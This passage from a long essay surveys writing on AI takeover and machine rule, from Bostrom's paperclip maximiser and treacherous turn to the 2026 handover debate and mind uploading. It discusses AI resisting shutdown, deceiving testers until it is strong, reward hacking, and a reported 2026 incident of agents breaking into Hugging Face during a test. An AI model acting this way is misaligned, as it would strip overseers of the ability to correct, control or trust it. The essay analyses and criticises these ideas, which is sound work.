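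Yet in the novel HAL kills only after learning of the plan to disconnect it, and in the film it tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. A machine that must complete a mission has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if its orders are consistent.

### Control as a means to other ends

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turns that reason into a general argument. He holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in existence, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and gains more resources. For example, a machine built to cure malaria and one built to count grains of sand would both achieve less if someone switched them off.

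His best-known example is an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. At first it simply runs the factory well. As it grows more capable, it can also take account of its owners. Suppose that it expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps running and a million if they switch it off soon, and that it puts the chance of their doing so at 10 per cent. Then it expects

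0.9 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 900,100,000 paperclips.

If the machine could make itself impossible to switch off, it would expect to make the full billion paperclips, 99.9 million more than if it could still be switched off. This gives it a reason to prevent the switch-off even if it has no fear of death. The same calculation would apply if it made postage stamps.

A failed attempt to escape human control would probably get the machine switched off at once, so it does better to cooperate while it is weak. Bostrom calls the point when it becomes strong enough to stop cooperating the "treacherous turn". Until then, a machine with the goal of making paperclips would behave like one that really shared its owners' aims, so it would be hard to tell them apart by testing. After the turn, the AI converts the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips, killing people because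 they might interfere and because they contain useful atoms.

Bostrom argues that asking for a million paperclips, rather than as many as possible, would not solve the problem, because the machine can never be completely certain it has made a million. If it is 99.9 per cent sure and nothing else matters to it, it can only improve on the remaining 0.1 per cent, so it would go on recounting, building better sensors and making spares. Telling it to stop once it is 99 per cent sure seems a real improvement, but Bostrom points out that the machine could still reach 99 per cent by an extreme plan.

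Wiener's factory merely overproduces, and its owner can close it once he finds out. Bostrom's paperclip AI starts with a badly chosen goal, but it also has reasons to stop its owner from finding out and from shutting it down. People often leave this out when they retell the story as another tale about a wish granted too exactly. The AI would have the same reasons if it made a different product. To remove them, the owner would have to give it a goal that people's power to correct it does not threaten, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a very capable machine.

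### Whether only evolved animals want to dominate

The main objection to all such stories is that they give machines an animal's motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, and those who cared about winning left more children. Machines have no such history, and intelligence alone doesn't supply the wish, since some very intelligent people show no interest in power. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made much the same point.

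Čapek partly agrees with this objection. Robots without Gall's changes show no ambition of their own, and when Alquist asks why they destroyed humanity, Radius answers that slaughter and domination "are necessary if you would be human beings", and tells him to read history. Radius takes his idea of mastery from us. The objection is therefore strong against a revolt of resentful machines, at least for machines that nobody has given emotions like ours.

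This objection is much weaker against instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume any wish to dominate. A chess program defends its queen because games are harder to win without one, even though it never evolved a fear of losing it. A machine could likewise seek money, computers or political influence because they were useful, without any appetite for them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

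The chess program also shows the limits of this reply. It will sacrifice anything on the board to win, but it never tries to stop its owner from unplugging the computer, because it considers only chess moves. Instrumental reasons affect a machine's conduct only if it can plan about the wider world, pursues a goal that reaches far enough into the future, and has some chance of success. Even then, other reasons may outweigh them. A machine that could achieve its goal by trading with people might find that a takeover would consume resources and risk failure. The argument therefore applies to very powerful planners with open-ended goals, but barely applies to a system that answers one question and stops.

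Machines may also acquire animal motives indirectly. Marshall's self-copying machines might acquire them by competing for fuel. Language models might acquire them from the human writing they are trained on, which is full of ambition and revenge and includes stories of rogue AI. Radius had similar exposure to human writing, because Helena put him in the library so that he could read everything.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

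Bostrom shows what a machine with a dangerous goal would have reason to do, but someone still has to explain why developers would build one with such a goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), the latter the president of MIRI, try to do so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them in detail. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read off from the numbers what it will aim at.
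2. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks makes it behave as though it wants things, because persistence and finding ways around obstacles lead to success.
3. What it ends up wanting will not be what its developers intended.
4. A superintelligence with such wants would not satisfy them best by keeping people alive and free.
5. If it came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
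6. Developers cannot learn by trial and error here, because the first serious failure with a superintelligence would be the last.
7. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Researchers largely agree on the first premise. The second is the book's answer to Zador and LeCun, since it attributes goal-seeking to training without appealing to animal rivalry.

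The argument depends most on its third premise, which Yudkowsky and Soares support largely by analogy with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we ended up wanting things that merely went along with doing so. We like sweetness, which once signalled energy-rich food, and we now make sweeteners with almost no energy. We also use contraception. The analogy shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce creatures that want another. But developers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can test a system during training, then change the process if they dislike the results. How much this helps depends on whether their tests would detect a bad aim in a system that had a reason to hide it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

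Critics of the fourth premise say that a machine would need to care about us only slightly to spare us. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could use the whole solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving our planet alone. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that a billionaire doesn't hand a stranger a tiny part of his fortune merely because it is tiny. He is right that a sacrifice being small isn't a reason to make it. But some billionaires do give money away, and systems trained on human writing might acquire some concern for people, so the premise seems likely at best and far from certain.

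This matters because the book presents its conclusion as nearly certain, and that conclusion rests on six premises. To be 95 per cent confident of it, a reader would have to think each premise about 99 per cent likely, given the ones before it. A reader who gave each premise 80 per cent would arrive at about 26 per cent. That is far below the certainty the title implies, but still a higher risk than anyone would accept to board an aircraft.

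In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. This supports Wiener's worry about purposes badly put into machines, and is some evidence that agents will take access they were not given in order to achieve a narrow goal, but it does not show that they would seek lasting power. It also does not support the idea of a revolt by exploited workers, because the motive METR described does not involve a grievance.

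## Machines as benevolent rulers

A machine that wanted only what was good for people might also end up in charge of them, and some writers think this is the best future we can reach. They argue that human governments are often corrupt, ignorant or violent, and that a greater mind might govern better. They also argue that if superintelligence is coming anyway, people won't remain the most powerful beings on Earth for long, and should settle for making sure that their successors in power are kind.

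Novelists explored the idea of machines as benevolent rulers long before anyone proposed it as policy. Their machine rulers mostly mean well but rule in different ways.

### Protection, secrecy and threats

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town with orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer a free trial, then ask customers to sign over their property in return for care. Because almost everything people do carries some risk, the humanoids stop them from driving cars and using kitchen knives. When the inventor of the humanoids tries to destroy the machine that directs them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. Underhill, the main character, assures them that he is happy too, so that they won't operate on him.

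The humanoids' orders mention harm but leave out freedom, much as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory left out his profits. Adding the word "freedom" wouldn't fix them, because someone would still have to decide how much risk a free person may take. A ruler that lets people climb mountains, for example, has to accept that some will fall. The operations also show that if a ruler counts unhappiness as harm, it can remove the harm by changing the person instead of the person's situation.

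In Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four great computers called the Machines plan the world economy but leave daily life alone. War and unemployment have ended. Small faults appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal in Mexico that is two months late. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage by a movement opposed to the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines already know about their opponents and are causing the faults so that those opponents lose their positions. The Machines keep this secret because they may not harm humanity, and people would be hurt to learn that they no longer direct their own future.

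Calvin isn't troubled. She points out that humanity never directed its own future, and was always at the mercy of economic forces, the weather and war. She is right that few people in history have had much say over the price of bread. But people can try to replace a government once they find out it is making them hungry, and they have no such recourse against Machines they don't know are steering them. Secrecy also makes the Machines' good intentions impossible to check. When Byerley asks for an explanation, a Machine answers that the matter admits of none, which a Machine with bad intentions could also say.

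In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles because the computer has no temper or ambition. The government also makes it impossible to switch off so that no enemy can disable it. Colossus discovers a Soviet machine like itself and links with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles to make them restore it. In the 1970 film of the book, Colossus offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death".

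Colossus ends war between the great powers. It keeps the peace with threats, as nuclear states already did with one another, but nobody can threaten it back. Its makers had a sensible reason to leave out an off switch, since an enemy might have used it.

In Richard Brautigan's poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (1967), deer stroll past computers as if they were flowers, and people, freed from work, return to nature. The poem has no threats, secrets or government. Brautigan interrupts himself with pleas in brackets, such as "it has to be!", and readers still disagree about whether he meant the poem sincerely. It expresses the hope for kind machines very well, but doesn't say who decides what the machines watch for.

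### Who decides in the Culture

Iain M. Banks imagined a society run by benevolent machines in his novels about the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people, human and machine. Its admirers include some of the people now building AI. Banks gave the fullest account of its institutions in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, which a friend posted to an online discussion group for him in 1994. Artificial intelligences called Minds run the Culture's starships and most of its Orbitals, the ring-shaped habitats, ten million kilometres around, where most people live. The ships don't need a crew, and Banks describes the status of the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

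Anyone may still call a referendum on anything, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. The machine that runs the habitat usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as go-betweens. Voters have less power aboard a ship, though Banks says even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" when passengers ask for a detour to see a supernova.

Humans and Minds have equal votes, but Minds have more influence because they know far more than any human voter and control what happens after the vote. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly provokes a war with a cruel species, the Affront, to give the Culture an excuse to subdue it. No human voter hears of the plan. In his essay, Banks argues that planned economies failed in our world because they lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in choosing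 the goals. The Culture may not meet this standard either, since its citizens can certainly participate but it is doubtful how often they decide the outcome.

The Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Manners restrain the Minds too. In *Excession*, the other ships shun one that reads people's thoughts without permission. Their objection is reassuring, but no human could have stopped the ship, so privacy in the Culture depends on what Minds think of one another.

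### Leaving the Culture

Banks relies less on voting than on people's freedom to leave. He argues that states can control people on a planet because they can besiege them. Ships and space habitats are harder to control because they have to be nearly self-sufficient, and a government that destroys a rebellious one also loses whatever it produced. He therefore expects rebellions to keep happening, and writes that the forces of repression "need to win every time", while their opponents need to win only once.

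Whole communities have left the Culture in this way. Before its war with the Idirans, a religious empire, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those that voted against declared themselves neutral, and many never rejoined. Individuals may leave too, but they lose the Culture's technology. Contact, the Culture's diplomatic service, makes sure they don't start with too great an advantage over the people they join. It will also follow anyone who takes a ship and tries to set himself up as a god on a backward planet. That seems reasonable, though it means the Culture decides what a person may do after leaving it.

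People's choices in the Culture are also evidence of how well it treats them. Anyone can change sex over about a year. Banks suggests that if life were better for one sex, more people would choose that sex, and the imbalance would reveal the unfairness and create pressure to correct it. Likewise, if most people spent their lives drugged, everyone would know something was badly wrong with ordinary life. These are good tests because they don't require anyone to understand a Mind, but they work only if the Minds don't alter people's wishes, as Williamson's humanoids did.

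Banks says less about why the Minds are kind. Other AIs design them to enjoy existing and to want to understand things, and he thinks such a mind would find a universe filled with copies of itself boring. No conscious machine does drudgery, so the Minds have no reason to revolt as the robots do in *R.U.R.* But a curious, contented mind might not care about people, and Banks concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us.

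### What the Culture does to its neighbours

Contact has an intelligence service, Special Circumstances, which Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) calls its "dirty tricks section". In *The Player of Games* (1988), the service wants to bring down the Empire of Azad, a brutal state that chooses its emperor through a complicated game. Special Circumstances manoeuvres Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best players, into competing, partly through blackmail by a drone. His success destroys the empire, and he learns only afterwards that this was the purpose of his trip. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture meddles in Chelgrian politics to weaken the caste system and causes a civil war that kills billions.

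The Chelgrians had no vote on any of this. Within the Culture, everyone affected by a decision may vote on it, but this rule apparently does not extend to foreigners, whom the interventions affect most. Banks argues in defence that the Culture's prosperity would be rather empty if it did nothing for less fortunate people, and the Empire of Azad is vile enough that most readers are glad to see it fall. He also presents the opposing view through Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), who sides with the Culture's enemies, the Idirans, because he thinks that machines run the Culture. In Bella Caledonia's reading, Horza slowly discovers that he has been on the wrong side.

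The critic Alan Jacobs is less sure that the novels vindicate the Culture. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), he describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale, and finds dark places in it and perhaps "the seeds of its own critique". He argues that to understand the philosophy or its limits, one must first understand the Minds, who govern the worlds where the Culture's citizens live.

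Jacobs seems right about this. Liberals usually distrust rulers whom nobody can remove, yet the Culture's citizens owe their freedom to such rulers. Banks could reply that power in the Culture is spread among many Minds, which can restrain each other as they do over mind-reading. That protects against one bad Mind, but it is weaker against a fault that most Minds share, which is possible because AIs have designed one another for nearly all of the Culture's history, and it did not protect the Chelgrians.

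### The handover debate of 2026

In 2026, people in the AI industry began arguing about whether to attempt something similar through a "handover", a deliberate transfer of the direction of civilisation from humans to AI systems they judge trustworthy. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He wants AI to rule only if that serves human interests, so he is not a successionist. He regards the state as a service provider, like a refuse company, and thinks we should let machines provide the service if they can do it better.

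Alexander describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", starts from the fact that a would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers to cooperate. If AI replaces both, whoever commands the AI soldiers could seize power permanently. Dividing the command between the president and other officials would help only until they conspired. He therefore wants AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group.

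The name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. If so, it suggests an objection, because that army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to elected officials must judge for themselves when democracy is in danger.

In the next version, "President Claude", voters may elect an AI. Alexander imagines a candidate that is smarter, kinder and more honest than its human rivals, and closer to the voter's opinions, and asks what reason there could be to vote against it. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama weren't looking for a president who resembled them. The third version, a "Parliament of Angels", gives each citizen an AI representative that votes as the citizen would if they had more knowledge and time. The citizen can overrule it.

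Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the strongest version, which he calls "God". In this version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Alexander's main argument is almost the reverse of Banks's. He says that the defenders of freedom must win every time, while a would-be dictator needs to win only once. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so even a 20 per cent chance of having misjudged the AI might seem worth accepting. Banks and Alexander disagree because Banks expects rebels to be able to escape into space, while Alexander expects a dictator with AI soldiers to be able to stop them. Alexander's assumption seems more realistic, at least on Earth. But comparing 63 per cent with 20 per cent counts the risk from the AI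 only once. If the AI keeps improving itself or building successors, each new version could have different aims, and the risk would accumulate in the same way.

### Consent and self-rule

Teslo objects that even a comfortable handover would leave people living in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

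Her objection is much stronger against "God" than against the milder versions. Voters could have removed Obama after four years, and they could do the same to President Claude if it obeyed the constitution. Citizens in the Parliament of Angels can overrule their representatives at any time. But a vote to install "God" might be the last one that mattered, and it would bind people not yet born. Alexander's examples concern American voters, but an AI that arranged the world would rule everyone, including foreigners who had no vote.

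Nobody consents to being born under a particular government either, as a defender of handover can point out, but people born under a bad one can at least work to change it.

The argument became a public dispute in November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on views inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report cited unnamed sources who described a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should hand over authority to AI.

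Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him, Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which its advocates have recommended since ancient times as faster and more decisive than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". This is a better objection than doubting that the AI would be good, because it would apply even to Alexander's perfect candidate.

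The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports the denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In February, he told The New York Times that he favoured letting AI take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That is compatible with the denial, since a machine can perform a dangerous task without governing anyone. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order humans around. That is harder to reconcile with the denial, though predicting an outcome doesn't mean recommending it.

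Rejecting a handover doesn't provide an alternative to it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's public position has been consistent but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice. He thinks most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

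This dispute rests on a disagreement about what self-government is for. If people value it only because it usually produces better decisions than tyranny does, they should give it up once something else reliably decides better. If they also value making the decisions themselves, they would lose something even under a perfect ruler, just as an adult might resent a guardian who always chose well. Most people probably care about both, so they might accept some loss of self-rule to escape a serious risk of extinction or permanent dictatorship, but not just to get better-run hospitals.

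### What a handover would need

People would first need a way to verify that the AI was benevolent, and they don't have one. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback, lectured on the subject in 2026. The introductory summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026) reports his view that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and no proposed remedy is reliable yet.

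A good record wouldn't prove that an AI has good aims either. Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that an AI with bad aims would behave well for as long as it needed people's approval, as a presidential candidate would. Alexander avoids this problem by supposing that his candidate cannot lie, but real voters would have to find out whether that was true.

People would also need a way to take power back if they had misjudged the AI. The makers of Colossus left out the off switch because an enemy might use it, and Alexander's would-be dictators present the same problem, since any means the public has of removing a good AI may also be open to a tyrant. An AI might promise to step down if a majority asked. But once it commanded the army, the promise would be only as reliable as the AI, so people would again be depending on their original judgement of its character. For an independent safeguard,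 they would need to keep enough power to enforce the promise, and then the handover would not be complete.

The remaining possibility is that people would have good reason never to want the power back. The AI would then have to be right about morality as well as economics and medicine, and for as long as it ruled. In 1800, many educated Europeans would have been fully satisfied with an AI that governed wisely by their own standards and never let women vote. Even if nobody asked for the power back, the reason might be that the AI had altered their minds. By the end of Williamson's story, the humanoids have operated on their inventor's brain, and he no longer wants to stop them.

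## Humans who become machines

If people could become as capable as machines, they wouldn't need to trust or fear machine rulers. Several writers expect this to happen, ending the division between humans and machines. People might join their living brains to machinery, or they might upload their minds, which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there.

### Bernal's mechanical people

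In Butler's *Erewhon*, the writer friendlier to machines called an umbrella an extra limb. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* starts from much the same idea. An ape that picked up a stone was adding a foreign object to its body, and people later added clothes and spectacles. These all stay outside the living tissue, but Bernal thought the decisive step would be to put machinery inside it. He reasoned that people increasingly live by thinking, while a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in his food.

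Bernal imagines a physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood and connect its nerves to instruments. If the result is tolerable, the operation could become the normal end to an ordinary life. A person would spend 60 to 120 years in the flesh, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then go through an unpleasant stage like a chrysalis. He would emerge as a brain in a short cylinder, with an artificial heart and lungs, limbs like a crustacean's, and eyes that could switch between telescopes and microscopes. Bernal admits that this creature would look monstrous, but argues that the physiologist would at least be "better off than a dead man".

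If surgeons can connect a nerve to an instrument, they might also connect it to another person's brain. Bernal expected groups of people to link their brains permanently and share feelings and memories. New members would replace those who died, so the group could live more or less for ever. Synthetic parts would gradually replace the brain cells too, until none of the original living matter remained. He gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening.

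Bernal also saw a danger that later enthusiasts often overlook. The human mind evolved together with a body, and he thought people would probably operate before they knew what losing the body would do to the mind. The psychological effects might wreck the whole organism or greatly increase its powers.

Bernal doubted that everyone would become a machine. Scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might change themselves while everyone else enjoyed peace and plenty. Scientists' loyalty to the rest of humanity and their need to recruit talent from the whole population stood in the way of such a split, but Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken with time. The altered people might then reduce the unaltered population in self-defence, or they might move into space and leave the others the Earth, which could become a "human zoo" managed so cleverly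 that its inhabitants never noticed.

Bernal suggests that this should please both sides, since the scientists get their research and the humanists get the good life on Earth. But the people in the zoo are in much the same position as the citizens in Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict*, whom greater minds steer in secret. Merger therefore solves the problem of machine rulers only for those who merge. The other nine-tenths still have rulers, whose human ancestry doesn't guarantee that they will be kind.

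### Merger over billions of years

The English writer Olaf Stapledon gave these ideas their enormous timescale in *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows eighteen human species over two billion years, ending on Neptune. The third species builds the fourth, a race of giant brains that depend on machinery and attendants. The brains enslave their makers and later all but exterminate them. Eventually they discover that intellect alone can't tell them what is worth wanting, because they lack the bodies and instincts that would let them feel it. Bernal had worried about what a mind might lose with its body, and in Stapledon's book that loss is why the brains fail. They design a fifth species, with bodies, to replace them.

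In Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), whole worlds and then galaxies join into single minds, and the two billion years of human history are only a brief episode. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D* notes that Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface. Over such a long timescale, our species looks like an early version, and a reader may come to think of its replacement as normal. But Stapledon's outlook is not especially hopeful, since many of his human species end in disaster.

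The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought evolution had a destination. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death, he argued that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness grows with complexity. He believed humans had already surrounded the Earth with a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere. He expected this layer to draw together until it reached a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. He insisted that people would remain distinct within it, and that true union makes each person more fully an individual.

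In a scathing 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar objected that Teilhard used words like "energy" and "tension" as metaphors but reasoned as though they kept their scientific meaning. That criticism is fair. Nothing in the fossil record shows that minds must converge, and Teilhard's assurance about individuals rests on his faith.

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords end war and poverty on Earth. About a century later, human children develop strange powers and fuse into a single mind, which leaves to join the Overmind, a vast cosmic intelligence. Their parents can't follow them or even talk to them, and no more children are born. The last man on Earth watches the planet dissolve as the children depart.

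The children in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* do not merge with machines, but their transformation raises the same problem. They become far greater than their parents and no longer care about anyone who loved them. If becoming greater means losing everything we would recognise in ourselves, it is hard to see how it differs from dying out and being replaced by something impressive.

### Replacing a brain layer by layer

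Moravec wanted to cross over in person. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, complains that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He rejected genetic engineering because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and he doubted that anyone could bring them near the billions of a computer component. Moving the brain into a robot body would leave the same slow brain inside. He therefore looked for a way to get the mind out of the brain, and proposed this operation:

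1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, and scans the top few millimetres of the brain.
2. It writes a program that models this layer, and corrects the program until its signals almost perfectly match those of the living tissue.
3. The patient presses a button that makes electrodes send the program's signals to the rest of the brain, overriding the tissue's own. He presses and releases it several times, and should notice no difference.
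4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.
5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws its hand and the old body dies. The program then wakes up in a new body.

The procedure is persuasive because the patient never loses consciousness, so he can't point to a moment when he died. But if the program sends the right signals to the remaining brain, he will say that he notices no difference when he presses the button, whatever has happened to his experience. The test therefore shows that his behaviour has survived, but it shows that his experience has survived only if the right signals are enough to produce experience, which sceptics doubt.

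A successful patient could turn up his speed a thousandfold. He would have time to look up the equations of motion for a dropped cup before deciding whether to catch it. He would also be terribly bored, so he would probably edit his capacity for boredom and then enlarge his memory. He could also merge memories with other people. Someone else's skills would usually be better than his own, and Moravec thinks the temptation to substitute them would be overwhelming. In the long run he would "remember mostly other people's experiences".

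Moravec wanted "you and I, personally" to share in the future, but his proposal has an odd result. His patient becomes a machine to avoid being left behind, then has reason to replace himself piece by piece until little of him is left. Moravec accepts this and compares it to the way sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, but someone who became a machine hoping to live for ever might feel cheated.

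### Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines by adding to their brains. He bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each advance in information technology helps engineers design the next one, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when he published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Over roughly eighteen years, that is a doubling about every sixteen months.

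Kurzweil argues that this trend, combined with progress in biology and nanotechnology, will let people extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving them millions of times the computing power they were born with. He calls this the Singularity. Vinge used the word for a future that humans can't foresee, but Kurzweil thinks people will improve their minds quickly enough to keep up with it.

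Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps nearly all of the theory from his 2005 book, including the prediction that the Singularity will arrive in 2045. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes it as more of a progress report than a sequel. Kurzweil can now cite language models as evidence, and he says an AI must make itself seem less capable to pass for human. He spends less space answering his critics but returns to the subject of consciousness. He argues that consciousness probably comes from the way the brain arranges information, so a digital copy of the brain could have it too. He compares this to a picture file, which looks the same on any kind of disk, though the comparison assumes that a mind can be stored in a file.

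*Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review in Nautilus, objects that technological history is full of diversions and dead ends. Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, surgery to open the skull won't become easier as a result. Kurzweil's vision requires safe devices that can exchange signals with enormous numbers of living neurons, and the price of computing measures progress on only part of that problem.

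The cloud would also have an owner, and The New Republic's reviewer complains that Kurzweil shows little suspicion of companies and governments. Someone with half his mind in a company's data centre would be in serious trouble if the company raised its prices, and in worse trouble if it went bankrupt.

### A scan that leaves the original alive

Even if uploading works perfectly, it is unclear whether the person who pays for it gets to live in the computer. Kurzweil (2023) gives a good test case in *Who am I + What am I*, where technicians scan him while he sleeps and make an exact copy. When they tell him in the morning that he now exists in a more durable form and that they won't need his old body, he replies that he "may beg to differ".

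Kurzweil first concludes that the copy is not him. It has all his memories, but he might never learn that it exists, and the two lead different lives once it is made. If the technicians destroyed the original, he would die, even if nobody else noticed.

Kurzweil then finds that the same reasoning applies to gradual replacement, as in Moravec's operation. That also ends with a new version and no old one, so it should kill him too. But his body already replaces most of its molecules all the time, so he would be constantly dying. He leaves the puzzle unsolved.

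One reply is that two processes can end in the same state without being equivalent. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one at a time over many years, the owner still has the same ship. If the yard builds an identical ship next door, he has two. A person might likewise survive slow replacement but not a scan. This distinction is hard to apply to Moravec's operation, which is gradual but leaves a single claimant only because the surgeon discards the old tissue. Suppose the surgeon instead kept each layer alive and put the brain back together afterwards. The patient would wake up in his own head, next to a machine that remembered the operation as clearly as he did.

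Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, takes the opposite view, which he calls pattern identity. It holds that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". Moravec compares a person to a message, which remains the same message however many copies a printer makes. If someone destroys either copy at the instant of copying, nobody dies, because the pattern continues in the other. But the copies diverge as they live, and after a year apart, killing either would be murder. If the technicians wake Kurzweil an hour after the scan, Moravec would say that killing him loses little more than an hour of one person's life.

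That seems wrong, because there are two people in the room from the start. If a technician pricks Kurzweil's finger, the copy feels nothing. A message can be in two places because it has no experiences, but pain is felt by a particular person. Also, if the sleeping Kurzweil is the same person as both the man who wakes in bed and the copy, then they must be the same person as each other. Yet a year later one may be dead and the other in good health. Moravec calls the fear of dying when you have a recent backup an "evolutionary hangover", but this assumes that the backup saves you, which is the point in dispute.

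The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a third answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which is that identity is not what matters in survival. His main argument uses an imaginary brain operation and runs roughly as follows:

1. If surgeons moved half your brain into a new body and destroyed the rest, and that half carried your memories and character, you would survive.
2. If they moved each half into a different body, there would be two people, each related to you just as the single survivor was.
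3. You can't be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say that you are one and not the other. So you are neither.
4. But this outcome can't be as bad as death, because each half has everything that would have counted as survival if the other had failed.
5. So what matters is something other than identity.

Parfit thought that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person today with someone tomorrow. A copy has this as fully as you do. He considered a version of Kurzweil's case in which a scanner sends a copy to Mars but damages the original's heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit held that the copy's survival is about as good for the original as ordinary survival, though he admitted he found this hard to believe fully.

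The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that identity and continuity always go together in ordinary life. If one occurs without the other in a strange case, we might extend our concern to that case without giving up our concern for ourselves everywhere else. This weakens Parfit's conclusion, but it doesn't restore the simple view that a copy is worth nothing to the person copied. A dying mother might reasonably want a copy who would love her children and finish her work, even if she expected to experience none of it.

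The technicians should not kill Kurzweil, who is awake and wants to live. Nothing in Parfit's argument justifies killing him on the grounds that someone similar is doing well.

### If uploading works

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) opens from the point of view of a Copy, Egan's term for an uploaded person. Paul Durham wakes up as a Copy and remembers choosing to be scanned. He is horrified, and tries to use the option that lets a Copy end its own existence. The original Durham has disabled it, because he wants to run experiments and his earlier Copies all quit. The Copy shares all of the original's memories up to the scan, but he doesn't accept that the original's agreement to the experiments binds him.

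Copies in Egan's novel also need money to run, whereas Moravec's patient can adjust a speed dial. Even the richest Copies run about seventeen times slower than a living brain, and the poor run slower still, so the outside world seems to them to move too fast. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the opposite problem, in which uploads become so cheap to copy that their wages collapse. Uploading would free people from disease and old age, but whoever controlled the computers could pause them, copy them or run them in conditions they never chose. Nobody can do most of these things to a human body, so uploaded people would need legal protections that no country has had to write.

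### Whether machine minds arrive first

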